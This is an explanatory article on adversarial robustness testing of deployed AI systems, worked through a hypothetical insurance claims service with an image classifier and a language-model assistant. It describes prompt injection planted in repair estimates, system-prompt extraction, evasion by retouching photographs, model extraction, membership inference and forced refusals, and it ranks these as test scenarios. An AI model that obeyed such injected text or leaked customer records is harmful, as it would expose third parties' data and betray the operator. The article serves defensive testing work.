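# Adversarial robustness testing of deployed AI systems: confidentiality, integrity and availability

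## Deployed AI systems, attackers and the three security properties

Adversarial robustness testing means deliberately attacking an AI system under controlled conditions to learn what a real attacker could achieve. It belongs to adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on systems that learn their behaviour from data. Researchers described such attacks on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. Fraudsters use cruder versions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this work as its taxonomy of attacks, and much of the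 field's vocabulary follows it.

### The model, the system and an example

An attacker usually interacts with an AI system rather than with a model alone. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers, regulators and standards bodies use the two terms and proposed a working distinction between them. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the computation that uses them). A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other components. By this definition, the system includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model) and any database from which it retrieves documents.

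A test result for the model may not hold for the whole system. A model that writes a harmful database query does no damage until another component runs the query, and a filter in front of the model may stop an attack that works on the model alone. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that failures can arise from interactions between components, which makes it hard to know when tests of the model are enough.

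A hypothetical motor insurer handles claims online. A customer uploads photographs of a damaged car, and an image classifier grades the damage as minor, moderate or severe. The grade sets the payment band. The insurer trained this classifier itself, on photographs from past claims. The customer also uploads documents, such as repair estimates and police reports, and can ask questions in a chat window. A language-model assistant reads the documents, answers the questions and writes a summary for the claims staff. The insurer rents the language model from an outside provider and has tuned it further on old claims correspondence. The assistant can query a claims database that holds the names, addresses, payments and case notes of all customers. The service pays small claims automatically and sends larger ones to a member of staff.

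Attackers can reach this service through the photographs, the documents and the chat window. They can observe the damage grade, the assistant's replies and how long each takes to arrive, but only staff see the classifier's confidence scores. The documents need particular care because the customer often did not write them. A dishonest garage can put an attack into a repair estimate and let an unsuspecting customer upload it. The assistant also reads case notes from the database, which may contain text from earlier claimants.

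The service is also ordinary software, with passwords, servers and networks that attackers can attack. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force on testing recommended adding attacks on the AI component to the usual security tests. The committee kept the usual tests because it judged that traditional threats frequently outweigh the new ones.

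### Attacks on training and attacks in use

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters before the system is deployed. A fraud ring might file doctored claims for years, hoping that the insurer will train its next classifier on them. The classifier's parameters normally stay fixed after deployment, so an outsider then has to attack through its inputs, for example by retouching the photograph in a new claim.

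In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training and presents it after deployment. Testing is a poor defence against backdoors because, as the National Academies committee noted, nobody can feasibly try every possible trigger. Defenders therefore have to rely more on controlling where data and models come from. The remaining attacks work through inputs, and they make up most of what a tester can examine in a running system.

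Language models have their own weakness at this stage, called prompt injection. They receive instructions and data in a single stream of text, so a sentence in an invoice can work as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack that enters database commands through a form field. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user. In indirect prompt injection, a third party, such as the garage, plants the text in something the system will read, and the user is often the victim.

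### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Information security has long sorted harms under three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (2026) keeps the classical definition of integrity, which is that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. That definition is too narrow for a deployed model. If a claimant retouches a photograph, an insurer's model can give it the wrong grade even though the service's parameters, code and database are unchanged. For deployed AI, integrity must also mean that an attacker cannot make the system give wrong outputs or take unauthorised actions. Researchers broke integrity in this sense when they made a road-sign classifier misread signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

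Confidentiality means that an attacker cannot learn protected training data, details of the model, its instructions or its users' data. Researchers recovered more than 60 per cent of the hidden prompts for certain models and collections of prompts by using a small set of fixed requests, such as asking a model to repeat the whole conversation. An operator who watches only for wrong outputs will miss membership inference (deciding whether a given record was in the training data) and model extraction (reconstructing the model from its answers). *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a system can lose confidentiality through either attack while it works normally.

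Availability means that legitimate users get timely and affordable service during an attack. An attacker can hide a short text in a web page instructing a chatbot to carry out a long task before it answers. The definition includes cost because the operator pays for the computation, and an attacker may increase the bill without slowing the service for anyone.

For the claims service the properties come to this:

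| Property | Image classifier | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Retouching a photograph does not change the damage grade | Text in a document does not make the assistant misstate a claim or run a query that the task does not need |
| Confidentiality | Nobody can work out from the grades whose photographs the insurer trained on, or build a copy of the classifier | Nobody can obtain another customer's records, the old correspondence or the system prompt |
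| Availability | Grades keep arriving promptly during an attack | One hostile document does not delay other customers, multiply the bill or stop the assistant from answering |

NIST's terms are slightly different. Vassilev and colleagues write of integrity violations, availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. They use "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as for personal data, and acknowledge that the traditional security term is confidentiality. The European Commission's *Article 15*, the AI Act's provision on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, uses the older term in listing "confidentiality attacks".

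For generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement. The attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, for instance by prompting the claims assistant to write a fraudulent email. The victim is often someone outside the system. A tester who prefers to keep three headings can file such cases under integrity, since an output that the owner has forbidden is a wrong output.

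The headings overlap in other places too. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that made harmless questions look risky, so that language models refused to answer them. This is a failure of availability because the user loses the service, but the attack works by causing a wrong output. A monitor that measures only response times would record those quick refusals as healthy responses. Vassilev and colleagues likewise classify injected text that forces an empty reply under availability. They list indirect prompt injection under all of the taxonomy's headings for harm to a generative system, because one technique can serve many ends. Extraction can also prepare for another attack, since an attacker who has copied the classifier can study the copy at leisure and then return with photographs more likely to fool the original.

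*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) combines confidentiality, integrity and availability in a single formal game between attacker and system, with one combined condition that every result must meet. This is convenient for proofs, but testers still need to treat the properties separately because a wrong grade, a leaked address and a ten-minute delay require different measurements. It is best to sort scenarios by the harm they do, even though the same attack will appear in more than one test.

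### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters. With an image classifier, this lets the attacker calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to push the model towards a wrong answer. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate which changes will help by making small ones and observing how the scores respond. The attack is harder with only the final classification, but still feasible. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

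In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, develops the attack with full white-box access to it, and sends the finished input to the real target. This often succeeds because different models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Language models also share weaknesses. Li and colleagues tuned their documents on models they could use freely and then tried them on other systems, without any feedback from the targets. Keeping parameters secret and limiting queries therefore protects a system less than its owner might hope.

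In the claims service, an outside fraudster has black-box access to both models. An employee who maintains the classifier has white-box access to it, but nobody at the insurer can inspect the rented language model's parameters.

A tester may use white-box access even when the expected attacker has none, since this approximates the worst case and finds weaknesses that a less informed search would miss. The tester may also need to know the defences, because an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence in place, is a much harder test than a standard attack. Readers of the result need to know which access the tester had. Choosing the scenarios includes deciding how much time and money and how many queries to allow the attacker.

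### The parts of a test

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a repair estimate with hidden instructions can make the assistant fetch another customer's record. The *attack scenario* defines the attacker, the interface they use, their knowledge and budget, and their goal. Here, a garage with black-box access uploads a document to obtain personal data. The *test* is the defined procedure for carrying out the scenario and recording a verdict for each trial. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the tester might write 50 hostile estimates and submit each ten times, for a total of 500 trials.

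Each trial needs a *test oracle* to determine whether the attacker succeeded. The oracle may be a rule, a program, another model or a person. Here, a program that checks the database log for queries on other customers' records would work. A program that searches the assistant's replies for other customers' names would be worse, because it would miss a reply that gave away an address without a name.

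A *metric* is a number computed from the verdicts. The most common is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials, or of targets, on which the attacker reaches the goal. The two versions can differ widely. If 30 of the 500 trials succeed, and those successes come from 20 of the 50 target documents, the rate is 6 per cent of trials but 40 per cent of targets. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to the risk from a garage that can try again.

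The *acceptance criterion* comes last and is the value that the metric must reach for the system to pass. The insurer might require that no more than one of the 50 documents ever succeeds, and the assistant would fail under that criterion. The insurer should fix this value before testing, taking any legal duties into account, because a team that has already seen a result of 6 per cent will find it easy to decide that 10 per cent was tolerable.

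### Why ordinary accuracy does not predict behaviour under attack

Developers normally measure a classifier's accuracy on a random sample of inputs that it did not see in training. This estimates the probability that the model is right on an input drawn at random from the same source. An attacker instead searches for a permitted change to a given photograph that makes the model misclassify it, and needs only one. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within a stated limit. It can be far lower than ordinary accuracy, and it cannot be higher if the limit also allows leaving the input unchanged.

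A model can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size. For example, a model might multiply each of *n* pixel values by a weight of size *w*, positive or negative, add up the results, and grade the damage in a photograph as severe when the sum passes a threshold. Random noise that moves each value up or down by a small amount ε largely cancels out, and typically shifts the sum by about ε × *w* × √*n*. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every value by ε in the direction that raises the sum, which shifts it by ε × *w* × *n*, or √*n* times as much. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's effect is about 388 times greater. Real image classifiers are more complicated, but many behave roughly this way for small changes to a given photograph.

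High accuracy is not evidence that a system will withstand attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, and that training for robustness often reduces accuracy somewhat. For language models, Villa and colleagues likewise define correct behaviour without an attacker and security against one as separate requirements. An assistant may summarise ten thousand ordinary invoices without error and still follow an attacker's instructions in the first invoice that contains them.

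A single retouched photograph that changes the model's answer from "minor" to "severe" proves that the weakness exists, provided that the oracle judged correctly and the tester kept within the attacker's limits. A run of failed attacks proves much less. If the attacker may change each of those 150,528 values by up to four steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a single photograph has up to 9 to the power of 150,528 variants, a number with more than 140,000 digits. Testers can't try a meaningful share of these, so they use search methods, which may find nothing because the model is strong or because the search was weak.

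Researchers have often assumed that a defence was robust because it withstood the attacks they tried. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. In one study, adaptive attacks got past 13 published defences. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit. Good results on one kind of change also don't carry over to another, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress, so a classifier that withstands retouching may still fail on a photograph taken through a dirty lens.

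Some methods can prove mathematically that no change within a stated limit will alter a model's output on a given input, which failed attacks cannot show. These methods usually reduce accuracy or increase computing time, and the proof doesn't cover anything outside the limit. For example, a guarantee against small changes to pixels doesn't help when a claimant submits a genuine photograph of somebody else's wreck.

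## Choosing the attack scenarios to test

Nobody can test every attack on the claims service, so the tester needs a short list that still covers the serious harms. To build it, the tester considers what the system holds, how people reach it, who would gain from attacking it, and what knowledge and resources those attackers would have. Published catalogues of attacks help the tester find scenarios they have missed.

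### Assets, interfaces and gains

The tester starts with an inventory of the system's assets, interfaces and outputs. Assets are whatever an attacker may want to steal, change or use up. In the claims service, they are the payments, the claims database, the training photographs, the classifier's parameters, the old correspondence, the system prompt and the computing budget. The interfaces are the photographs, documents, chat window and retrieved case notes. Outputs are included because attackers learn from them.

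The inventory should also show who is responsible for each component. *AI Security Overview*, published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that issues guidance on software security, describes three arrangements, in which an organisation uses a hosted model, runs a model from an outside source, or trains or adapts one. Many products combine these, so OWASP recommends recording responsibilities for each component. The insurer is responsible for all of its classifier and for the database permissions, but shares responsibility for the assistant with the provider whose model it tuned. OWASP also suggests asking what a model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, "and with whose privileges". The claims assistant can read every customer's record, whoever is chatting, so one successful injection could expose any of them.

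For each property, the tester then asks who would gain from breaking it, because the answer can change the scenario. If the service pays moderate claims automatically and sends severe ones to staff, a claimant with a scratched door does better with the grade "moderate" than with "severe", because nobody will look at the photograph. The test should then aim for "moderate". On confidentiality, someone hunting for a former partner wants an address, while a competitor wants a copy of the classifier. On availability, an extortionist can demand money to stop an attack that stalls the service.

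### The attacker's budget

Each scenario also needs a limit on the attacker's money, time and queries. OWASP's *Input threats* gives typical numbers of queries for common attacks:

| Attack | Typical queries to the target |
|---|---|
| Evasion (altering an input so that the model gets it wrong), without knowledge of the model | Thousands |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | About a tenth as many |
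| Adversarial patch (a small, localised change to an image) | Tens |
| Transfer attack | None |
| Membership inference | One for a known person, many for a search through a long list |
| Prompt injection or extraction of training data | Dozens to hundreds, or one standard input |
| Copying a model | Grows with the variety of inputs |

These figures are rough, and Vassilev and colleagues give a lower figure for black-box evasion. It is safer to work out the budget from what the deployment allows. Suppose the claims service accepts 40 photographs a day from each account. A fraudster with five accounts can then collect 40 × 5 × 30 = 6,000 grades in 30 days, which is enough for many evasion attacks.

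Rate limits slow attacks that need many queries. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days at one query a minute, and the operator may notice it before it finishes. Rate limits don't stop an injection that works on the first attempt, and an attacker can get around them by using several accounts.

### Catalogues of attacks

*Input threats* is part of the OWASP AI Exchange, a public guide to AI security. It groups attacks on a deployed system under six headings: evasion, prompt injection, forged messages between agents, extraction of sensitive data, copying of the model, and exhaustion of resources. These include attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a tester can check a draft list against them in a few minutes. Conventional attacks are on another page of the Exchange, so a tester who used only this one would miss, for example, a thief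 who logs in to the claims database with a stolen staff password.

The OWASP AI Testing Guide is closer to a work plan. SecureLayer7's *AI Pentesting*, a security company's introduction to the guide, dates version 1.0 to November 2025. The guide's OWASP file list has 32 tests: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. Going by their titles, 16 clearly concern attacks on a system in use:

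- **Application (nine):** direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, leaks of users' inputs, unsafe outputs, limits on agents, disclosure of the prompt, manipulation of embeddings (the numerical form in which a system stores text for retrieval) and model extraction.
- **Model (three):** evasion, membership inference and inversion, which means reconstructing training data from a model's behaviour.
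- **Infrastructure (three):** resource exhaustion, violations of plugin boundaries and misuse of capabilities.
- **Data (one):** exfiltration at runtime.

A seventeenth, on exposure of training data, could concern either the running model or the stored files. Five more deal with poisoning, the supply chain or theft during development. The other ten cover matters such as bias, hallucination and consent, which are worth testing but can arise without an attacker. Only one title, resource exhaustion, concerns availability, and none mentions the forced refusals that Li and colleagues produced.

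MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS divides attacks into tactics (what the attacker wants at a given stage) and techniques (how the attacker gets it). According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, it had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 84 by November. Many of the additions concern agents. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so a scenario list drawn from it needs regular review. A technique is only one step in an attack, and the tester still has to specify the attacker, budget and goal, and work out whether the attack would compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability.

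### Dropping scenarios

A tester can drop scenarios that cannot happen in a given deployment, if the reason for ruling them out is sound. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners why they considered particular attacks irrelevant. For evasion, the most common reasons were that attackers could not reach the inputs (11 replies), that the attack did not fit the use case (10) and that nobody would be motivated to try (7). A tester can check whether attackers have access but can only guess at their motives, so a presumed lack of motive is a poor reason to drop a serious scenario. Five replies were based on the training data, which evasion does not alter, so a second person should review the exclusions to catch such errors.

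For the claims service, the tester might exclude the scenario in which an outsider uses the classifier's confidence scores to guide the retouching of a photograph, because customers receive only the grade. To confirm this, the tester inspects the data that the service sends to a customer's browser and asks the assistant for the scores, in case staff have copied them into case notes. The record should contain the reason for the exclusion, the results of both checks and the change that would require reconsidering it, such as a plan to show scores to garages. Retouching guided by grades alone stays on the list of scenarios to test.

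An owner may also accept a real risk. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to leave the related attacks out of testing but keep a record of them, because circumstances and risk tolerance change. If the team ran out of time to test a category of attack, OWASP says the report should list that category as a finding. Otherwise, readers might assume the system passed.

### Writing a claim that a test can refute

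Each remaining scenario needs a statement of what the system should withstand. Owotogbe and colleagues call this a robustness claim. It names the object under test, its acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. "The assistant is secure against prompt injection" is too vague to test, because two teams could reach opposite verdicts and both be right. A testable version fills in all four parts:

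| Part | Vague claim | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The assistant | Version 3.2 of the assistant, with the filters, system prompt and database permissions that customers meet |
| Acceptable behaviour | Is secure | It runs no query on another customer's record |
| Attack conditions | Against prompt injection | A garage that has not seen the system prompt uploads estimates of up to four pages, after practising with 200 |
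| Acceptance criterion | None | The tester submits 50 hostile estimates ten times each, and no more than one ever succeeds |

The testable claim clearly does not cover version 3.3 or instructions typed into the chat window.

### Evidence of attacks in practice

Ideally, the tester would rank scenarios by how often each attack happens and how much damage it does, but there is little evidence on frequency. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper by French AI and cybersecurity specialists, describes attacks on AI as not yet systematic or widespread.

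ATLAS has better evidence on particular techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS has given each technique a maturity level since September 2025. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. One incident is enough for the top level, so the label doesn't show whether a technique is used every day or has been used only once. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter report that the phase of work ending in April 2026 added more than 20. Some of that growth may reflect better reporting.

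Agents have become a particular concern. MITRE (2026) mapped attack patterns against OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without constant supervision, to find the techniques that attackers depend on. These techniques are good scenarios to test because blocking one may stop several attacks.

In an older survey by Grosse and colleagues, three of the 139 respondents described evasion and two described poisoning. In two of the evasion cases, the respondents doubted that the evasion was deliberate. The survey predates the wide use of language-model assistants, so it provides little evidence about prompt injection.

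### Ranking by impact and ease

Without reliable frequencies, testers can use the ease of an attack as a rough substitute for its likelihood. Hub France IA scores both impact and ease from 1 to 3:

- Impact = (availability + integrity + confidentiality + reliability) / 4
- Ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) / 5

Reliability here means how far the system's results remain fit for their purpose. A higher ease score means an easier attack. For example, time scores 3 if the attack takes a day or less and 1 if it takes weeks or months. Access scores 3 if any member of the public can attempt the attack and 1 if the attacker needs administrator rights. The resulting scores are then rounded to low, medium or high.

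Averaging the scores hides serious harm. In Hub France IA's own example, an attack with a high impact on both availability and reliability is rated medium, since (3 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2. A leak of customers' addresses that leaves everything else intact scores (1 + 1 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds up to medium. But the scorer may mark a criterion "not applicable" and leave it out of the average, and doing this for the three low scores raises the same leak to high. Averaging also distorts the rating for ease. An attack that needs administrator's rights but is otherwise trivial scores (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 5 = 2.6, which rounds to "easy", although hardly anyone can carry it out.

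Hub France IA acknowledges that the scores are subjective and need adapting to each organisation. It calls the time score particularly fragile, because an attack that took a day three years ago may be quicker now. Scoring is still useful because it makes a team state its assumptions, but a difference of 0.2 between scores means little.

For the claims service, it is better to use the highest impact score than the average, and to leave the ease score unrounded. The tester sorts the scenarios by impact, then orders those with equal impact by ease. This also follows OWASP's warning not to dismiss rare but severe outcomes because few people have observed them.

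In the scenario where the garage wants another customer's record, time scores 2 because the garage needs several days of practice, and resources score 3 because a laptop is enough. Expertise scores 2 because public tools exist. Knowledge scores 2 because the garage must know that the assistant can query a database. Access scores 3 because anyone can buy a policy and open an account. The average is 12 / 5 = 2.4.

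The same method gives the following list. Every attacker is an outsider with black-box access, and the budgets and scores are illustrative.

| Property | Scenario | Budget | Impact | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A garage uploads an estimate with hidden instructions to obtain another customer's record | 200 practice documents | 3 | 2.4 |
| Integrity | A claimant retouches a photograph of minor damage so that the classifier grades it moderate | 6,000 grades from five accounts in a month | 3 | 2.2 |
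| Confidentiality | A customer gets the assistant to repeat old claims correspondence from its training | 300 chat messages | 3 | 2.2 |
| Confidentiality | A customer gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt | 50 chat messages | 2 | 3.0 |
| Integrity | A garage's estimate makes the assistant tell staff, falsely, that an engineer has inspected the car | 20 documents, without sight of the summaries | 2 | 2.8 |
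| Availability | A document sets the assistant a very long task, which delays other customers and raises the bill | 20 documents, with reply times visible | 2 | 2.8 |
| Availability | Text from an old claim, now in the case notes, makes the assistant refuse to answer whenever it retrieves them | 100 practice documents | 2 | 2.4 |
| Confidentiality | A competitor copies the classifier from its grades | 60,000 grades from 50 accounts in a month | 2 | 2.2 |
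| Confidentiality | Someone works out whether a particular person's photograph was in the training data | 100 grades per person | 2 | 2.0 |

None of the top three scenarios concerns availability, so a team with time for only three tests would not learn whether an attacker can stall the service. The insurer should first test the highest-ranked scenario for each property, then work down the rest of the list.

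## Choosing the tests and metrics for each scenario

Once the scenarios are ranked, the tester has to decide how many different attacks to run in each one and which numbers to record. One successful attack can be enough to fail a system, but a pass needs more evidence because unsuccessful attacks prove much less.

### What the standards require

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds for robustness. It also concludes that the existing and planned standards are too general to fill the gap.

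ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft international standard on statistical methods, is stricter about procedure. Testers must set thresholds before the assessment and justify them. They must test each kind of disturbance separately where they can, and also test meaningful combinations. But the draft doesn't specify how many tests or metrics are enough. Neither does ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from a European standards body that compares about 20 attack techniques.

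A fixed number of tests would suit few systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, on kidney cancer, the researchers worried about deliberate manipulation and ran six attacks at three strengths each. In the second, on tuberculosis, they worried about a change of population, so they trained the model on Chinese X-rays and tested it on American ones.

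For adversarial robustness, ISO/IEC suggests measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, and names two common attacks as suitable methods. A tester who is free to choose could follow this advice with only one attack and one metric, and greatly overestimate the system's robustness.

### Three metrics as a minimum

A sensible minimum for any scenario is one metric for the attacker's success, one for the attacker's effort and one for performance without an attack. No standard sets this minimum, but a result can mislead badly when any of the three is missing. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, guidance for a set of tools that test image models, supports a similar approach of measuring performance first without an attack and then as the attacker's effort grows.

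Operators sometimes count only the attacks their defences stopped, which doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded. Suppose the insurer's filter blocks 480 of 500 hostile repair estimates. The other 20 may have fetched 20 customers' records or none, and the filter's log doesn't show which.

If the tester leaves out effort, readers can't tell whether a success rate of 6 per cent came from a garage that practised with ten documents or with ten thousand. For images, effort includes the size of the change as well as the number of queries. Testers usually measure size by the number of values changed (L0), the straight-line distance between the two images (L2), or the largest change to any single value (L∞). A robust accuracy of 60 per cent is much weaker evidence of robustness if the attacker could change each value by at most one step out of 255 than if the limit was eight. It is best to report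 success at several levels of effort, since a system may hold up at the chosen limit and fail just beyond it.

Measuring performance without an attack identifies systems that resist attacks because they don't do their job. For example, an assistant that refuses every request never leaks a record, and a classifier that grades the damage to every car as "minor" gives the same grade even if the claimant retouches the photograph.

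For the highest-ranked scenario under each property, the minimum could look like this:

| Scenario | Attacker's success | Attacker's effort | Performance without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A garage's estimate fetches another customer's record | Share of hostile estimates that ever succeed | Practice documents used, up to 200 | Share of honest estimates that the assistant summarises correctly |
| A retouched photograph gets the grade "moderate" | Share of photographs of minor damage that the classifier grades moderate | Size of the change and number of grades observed | Accuracy on untouched photographs |
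| A document sets the assistant a very long task | Share of documents that delay other customers beyond a set limit | Documents sent, up to 20 | Usual reply time and cost per claim |

Some scenarios need additional metrics. The long task also raises the bill, and a document could do that without delaying anyone, so cost under attack should be measured separately. An extra metric is worth recording if some value of it would change the decision about the system. Otherwise it mostly gives the team another chance to find a result that makes the system look good.

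### Coverage criteria

Software testers have long used coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that ran at least once during testing, to judge whether they have tested enough. Researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks, which consist of many small units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, in response to an input. ETSI describes several coverage measures for neural networks as test adequacy criteria, which are rules for judging a test's progress and deciding when to stop.

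Neuron coverage is the simplest:

Neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold *t* / all neurons

If a network has 1,000 neurons and 700 of them activate on at least one test photograph, coverage is 70 per cent. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines coverage this way. ETSI's printed formula instead counts a neuron only if every test input activates it. This looks like a mistake, because an extra test could then never raise coverage.

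In *k*-multisection coverage, the tester records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divides that range into *k* equal sections, and checks which sections the test inputs reach:

*k*-multisection coverage = sections reached, added up over all neurons / (*k* × number of neurons)

Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and this range is divided into *k* = 5 equal sections. Test inputs that produce activations of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of the five sections, or 40 per cent. Related criteria count the neurons that a test pushes outside their training range.

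Surprise adequacy measures how unlike the training data a test input is. The tester lists the activations that the input produces in a chosen set of neurons and compares this list, the activation trace, with the traces from training. There are two versions:

- Likelihood-based surprise = −log *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the trace of input *x*. A rare trace has a low density and therefore a high surprise.
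- Distance-based surprise = *a* / *b*, where *a* is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class, and *b* is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 the surprise is 0.5, and with *a* = 6 it is 1.5.

All of these need access to the inside of the model, which the insurer has only for its own classifier.

A bigger problem is that models with higher coverage don't seem to be more robust. Dong and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers, attacked them with three methods, and retrained them on the successful attacks to get 75 more. They compared coverage with two estimates of robustness across the models using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1, when two measures rank every pair of models in opposite orders, to 1, when they always agree. Neuron coverage had a correlation of between −0.16 and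 −0.29 with one of the robustness estimates, so models with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust by that estimate. It had no significant correlation with the other. Only one coverage criterion correlated positively with robustness, and it did so weakly and on only one of the two datasets.

Retraining a model on new tests that raised coverage did not reliably make it more robust. Dong and colleagues suggest that the criteria are too easy to satisfy, since a few inputs can produce high neuron coverage. They also point out that a programmer can fix a specific bug in ordinary software, whereas retraining in effect produces a new model, which may have new weaknesses.

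The study is limited because it used small images, the correlations varied between families of models, and both robustness measures were estimates rather than results of attacks. Still, later work has given little reason to trust coverage more. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (a 2025 survey) describes newer criteria that track clusters of activations, correlations between neurons and paths through several layers. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that Neural Coverage, one of the leading newer criteria, breaks two basic rules: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. Researchers have since applied coverage criteria to language models, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the criteria by what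 they count and how much computation they need.

ETSI cites the 2019 study and warns against using these metrics alone. Coverage should not be part of an acceptance criterion, but it can help the insurer notice that its test photographs do not activate part of the classifier, perhaps because none shows a car at night.

### Stop criteria

ETSI therefore proposes separate stop criteria, which measure robustness more directly. The tester sets a goal before testing and stops on reaching it.

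One such measure is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how strongly a model can magnify a change in its input. It is the smallest number *L* for which the following holds for every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′:

size of *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) ≤ *L* × size of *x* − *x*′

If the size of a change is measured by the largest change to any single value, the tester handles a fully connected layer by adding up the absolute values of the weights leading into each neuron and taking the highest total. In a simple network, multiplying the totals for all layers gives an upper limit on *L*. If two layers have totals of 3 and 4, the limit is 12, so changing each input value by at most 0.01 can move any output score by at most 0.12. The leading score could fall by 0.12 while a rival rises by 0.12, so changes of this size cannot alter the classification if the lead exceeds 0.24.

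But the product grows quickly. Ten layers with a total of 3 each give a limit of 59,049, which guarantees almost nothing even if the network is quite stable in practice. A method called CLEVER instead samples the model's behaviour around a given input and estimates the smallest change that could alter the classification. This estimate is often more useful, but it is not a proof.

The other two criteria state directly what the tester wants to know:

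- **Local robustness:** a model is locally robust at input *x* if every *x*′ within distance δ of *x* gets the same classification.
- **Global robustness:** a model is globally robust if, for any two inputs within distance δ of each other, the score for each class differs by at most ε.

Local robustness concerns one photograph, so the insurer's model could pass on a thousand test photographs and still fail on the next claim. Global robustness covers every possible input, but ETSI notes that checking it may be infeasible for large networks. In practice, most testers have to use attacks instead. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust on that input, so the robust accuracy that a tester measures is only an upper limit on the share of inputs for which the model is both correct and locally robust. A better set of attacks brings that limit closer to the true share.

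### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

An attack ensemble is a set of different attacks run on the same inputs. The standard ensemble for image classifiers is AutoAttack. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because published defences repeatedly proved weaker than their inventors had reported.

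Most of those inventors had relied on projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack. PGD calculates how each pixel value affects the model's error and moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error. It then brings the image back within the permitted limit if necessary, and repeats the process. Croce and Hein identified two reasons why PGD can fail against a weak model. The first is that the step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the search stuck. The second is that the usual measure of error, cross-entropy, barely responds to small changes in the image when the model is almost certain of its answer. The computer may round this response to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing one model's scores by a constant made PGD much more effective against it, without changing any of the model's decisions.

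AutoAttack has four components, and the tester doesn't have to tune any of them:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It keeps the cross-entropy measure.
- **APGD-DLR** replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is −(score of the correct class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score). Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves it unchanged, so a very confident model can't hide behind large scores.
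- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the classification.
- **Square Attack** alters square patches at random and keeps the alterations that help. It needs the model's scores but not its parameters.

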